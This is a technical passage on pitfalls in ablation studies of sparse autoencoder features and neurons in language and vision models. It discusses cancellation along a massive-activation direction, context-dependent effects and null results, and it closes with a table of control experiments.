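The percentages compare amounts of damage, not how much of each feature lies in either direction. The damage from the two parts also may not add up to the damage from the whole, because the loss is not a linear function of the edit.

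In GPT-2, removing only the part of a feature orthogonal to PC1 leaves the massive activation intact but does almost all the damage of removing the whole feature. We would expect this if ablation upsets a cancellation between features, but it doesn't prove that. The orthogonal part accounts for an even larger share of the damage in Gemma 2 9B, where the top features are mostly ordinary ones that recur in other SAEs. An ordinary feature has almost nothing along PC1, so removing its orthogonal part removes nearly all of it. Better evidence comes from dividing the sum of the orthogonal parts' squared lengths by the squared length of their sum. For features unusually well aligned with PC1, this ratio was 457 in Qwen and only 1.9 in Gemma 2 9B. For random sets of features it was about 1, which means no cancellation.

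This undermines rankings of features by ablation damage in the affected models, and any analysis that starts from the top of such a ranking. For example, the researchers tried to switch a model between "is" and "are" by changing five features chosen from the top 50. In Pythia 1.4B, this never worked until they excluded features aligned with PC1. It then worked 32 per cent of the time.

Most of the dictionary is unaffected. In GPT-2, the exclusion removed only 2.3 per cent of the live features, and 77.5 per cent of the new top 50 recurred in other SAEs. The new top 50 also had a much smaller average effect on the loss, 0.013 instead of 0.097. The problem also depends on the SAE's design. The L1 penalty discourages cancelling pairs because they increase total activation, which is 166.7 for the two features above but would be only 100 for a single feature along PC1. With ReLU SAEs trained with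 that penalty, at least 95 per cent of the top 50 recurred in every model. Anthropic used such SAEs for its one-layer transformer and Claude 3 Sonnet, so this finding gives little reason to doubt those results.

Ablating a single neuron can also mislead, although the damage will be the same each time because it doesn't depend on an SAE's arbitrary way of dividing up PC1. The paper cites work that traced the massive activations to individual weights in early MLP layers, whose removal can severely degrade a language model. Ablating a neuron that helps produce these activations could therefore ruin the output without revealing any concept that the neuron represents.

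### Effects that change with the context

Most ablation studies report an average over many texts, which can hide large differences between texts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ablated the same feature of Gemma 2 2B in up to 64 contexts where it was active. For each context, they recorded how much every token's logit changed relative to a run with the unedited reconstruction. They measured agreement as the average cosine similarity between the changes in each pair of contexts. Agreement is 1 if the ablation always pushes the logits in the same direction and near 0 if the directions are unrelated.

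The first features examined help the model recall which country a city is in. The table covers those with at least eight usable contexts, in three kinds of SAE. (Matryoshka SAEs learn nested dictionaries of increasing size.) In a low-dimensional pattern, the changes varied but stayed mostly within a few directions.

| SAE | Features tested | One consistent direction | Low-dimensional pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
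| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 14.0% |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 36.3% |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 1,750 | 6 | 30.3% |

The second group of features were active in nearly every example of a task such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt or applying a made-up rule. Of 239 such features, counted once for each task they were selected for, only three had one consistent direction and another three had a low-dimensional pattern.

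These features still affected the model's accuracy in a task where the prompt assigned labels to made-up combinations of words. Ablating nine TopK features together reduced accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent on examples the model normally got right, while ablating nine random features with similar activity left it at 93.6 per cent on average. A feature can therefore be important without favouring any particular tokens. One that supports copying should make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" more likely in another. A researcher who tested it only on prompts about fruit might conclude that it represents fruit.

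The test for a consistent direction is strict, which probably makes the effects look more erratic than they are. Hoang and colleagues counted every context with a nonzero effect, regardless of size, so a feature that did almost nothing in most contexts would appear inconsistent. They also compared changes across the whole vocabulary, where many small effects may be noise, as seemed to be the case for the Arabic-script feature. The choice of country features is also doubtful. The selection method kept 12,900 of the 65,536 features in the ReLU SAE, and about a fifth of a dictionary is unlikely to concern countries.

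Interventions on neurons should be just as liable to mislead as interventions on features, because the later layers transform either kind of edit in a way that depends on the rest of the text. The effects may vary even more for polysemantic neurons than for features. To detect this variation, researchers need to repeat the ablation in many contexts and report the spread of effects as well as the average.

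### When the prediction doesn't change

The opposite mistake is to see little change and conclude that the model doesn't use the concept. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a network that sorts photographs into 70 families of aircraft with 92.2 per cent accuracy. An SAE on the network's last stage had 8,192 features. The researcher chose eight with recognisable themes, such as landing gear or the struts of a biplane, and tested each on the 50 image patches that activated it most strongly.

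Setting a single feature to zero never changed the predicted class, even when the edit covered all 49 positions in the image. Blurring the patch and its neighbours in the photograph changed the class in 22.0 per cent of cases, while blurring a random region changed it in 4.5 per cent. The study concludes that the features indicate parts of the image that matter, but that the evidence for each class is spread over several features and positions.

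That is plausible, but the two edits are far from equal. The larger blur covers up to nine of the 49 positions and removes everything visible there. Blurring only the selected patch changed the class in just 1.5 per cent of cases, against 0.5 per cent for a random patch. The classifier also assigned very high probabilities to its answers. Ablating a feature everywhere slightly lowered the correct class's logit but reduced its probability by less than 0.001, which is typical when the probability is already above 99 per cent. On such images, a feature could contribute real evidence even if removing it doesn't change the class.

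Self-repair can't explain the result, because only an averaging step and the final classifier follow the edited layer. Intervening on a single neuron can give the same kind of null result, because several neurons may contribute to the same computation, as in AlexNet. A null result from one neuron or feature needs to be followed up by ablating a group of related units and measuring logits as well as final answers.

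### Which controls to run

The table lists controls that would expose these mistakes.

| Control | What it can expose | Needed for neurons? |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the matching feature in an SAE trained from a second seed | The effect depends on one dictionary | Only to generalise to other models |
| Ablate random units with similar activity | Many other edits would have the same effect | Yes |
| Match the size of the change | One edit is simply larger | Yes |
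| Compare with the unedited reconstruction, or keep the reconstruction error in place | The SAE's errors cause the damage | No |
| Measure alignment with PC1 and remove the parallel and orthogonal parts separately | The edit disturbs a massive activation | Yes, especially in early layers |
| Repeat the edit in many contexts | The average hides different effects | Yes |
| Ablate related units together | Several units share the work | Yes |

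Random sets need to match the chosen features in activity as well as number, which those of Tiwari and colleagues did not. Hoang and colleagues matched how often and how strongly the features were active, and their random sets lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 7.9 percentage points, depending on the task and SAE. Under this stricter control, an effect must be larger to count as specific.

The controls also need different amounts of compute. The reconstruction baseline takes one extra run of the model per text, whereas a second seed requires training another SAE. Once a second SAE exists, Li suggests comparing features at the edited layer first and running the later layers only for edits whose final effect matters. At layer 6 of DINOv2, the edited-layer comparison took about 0.01 seconds per pair and the full test about 1.1 seconds.
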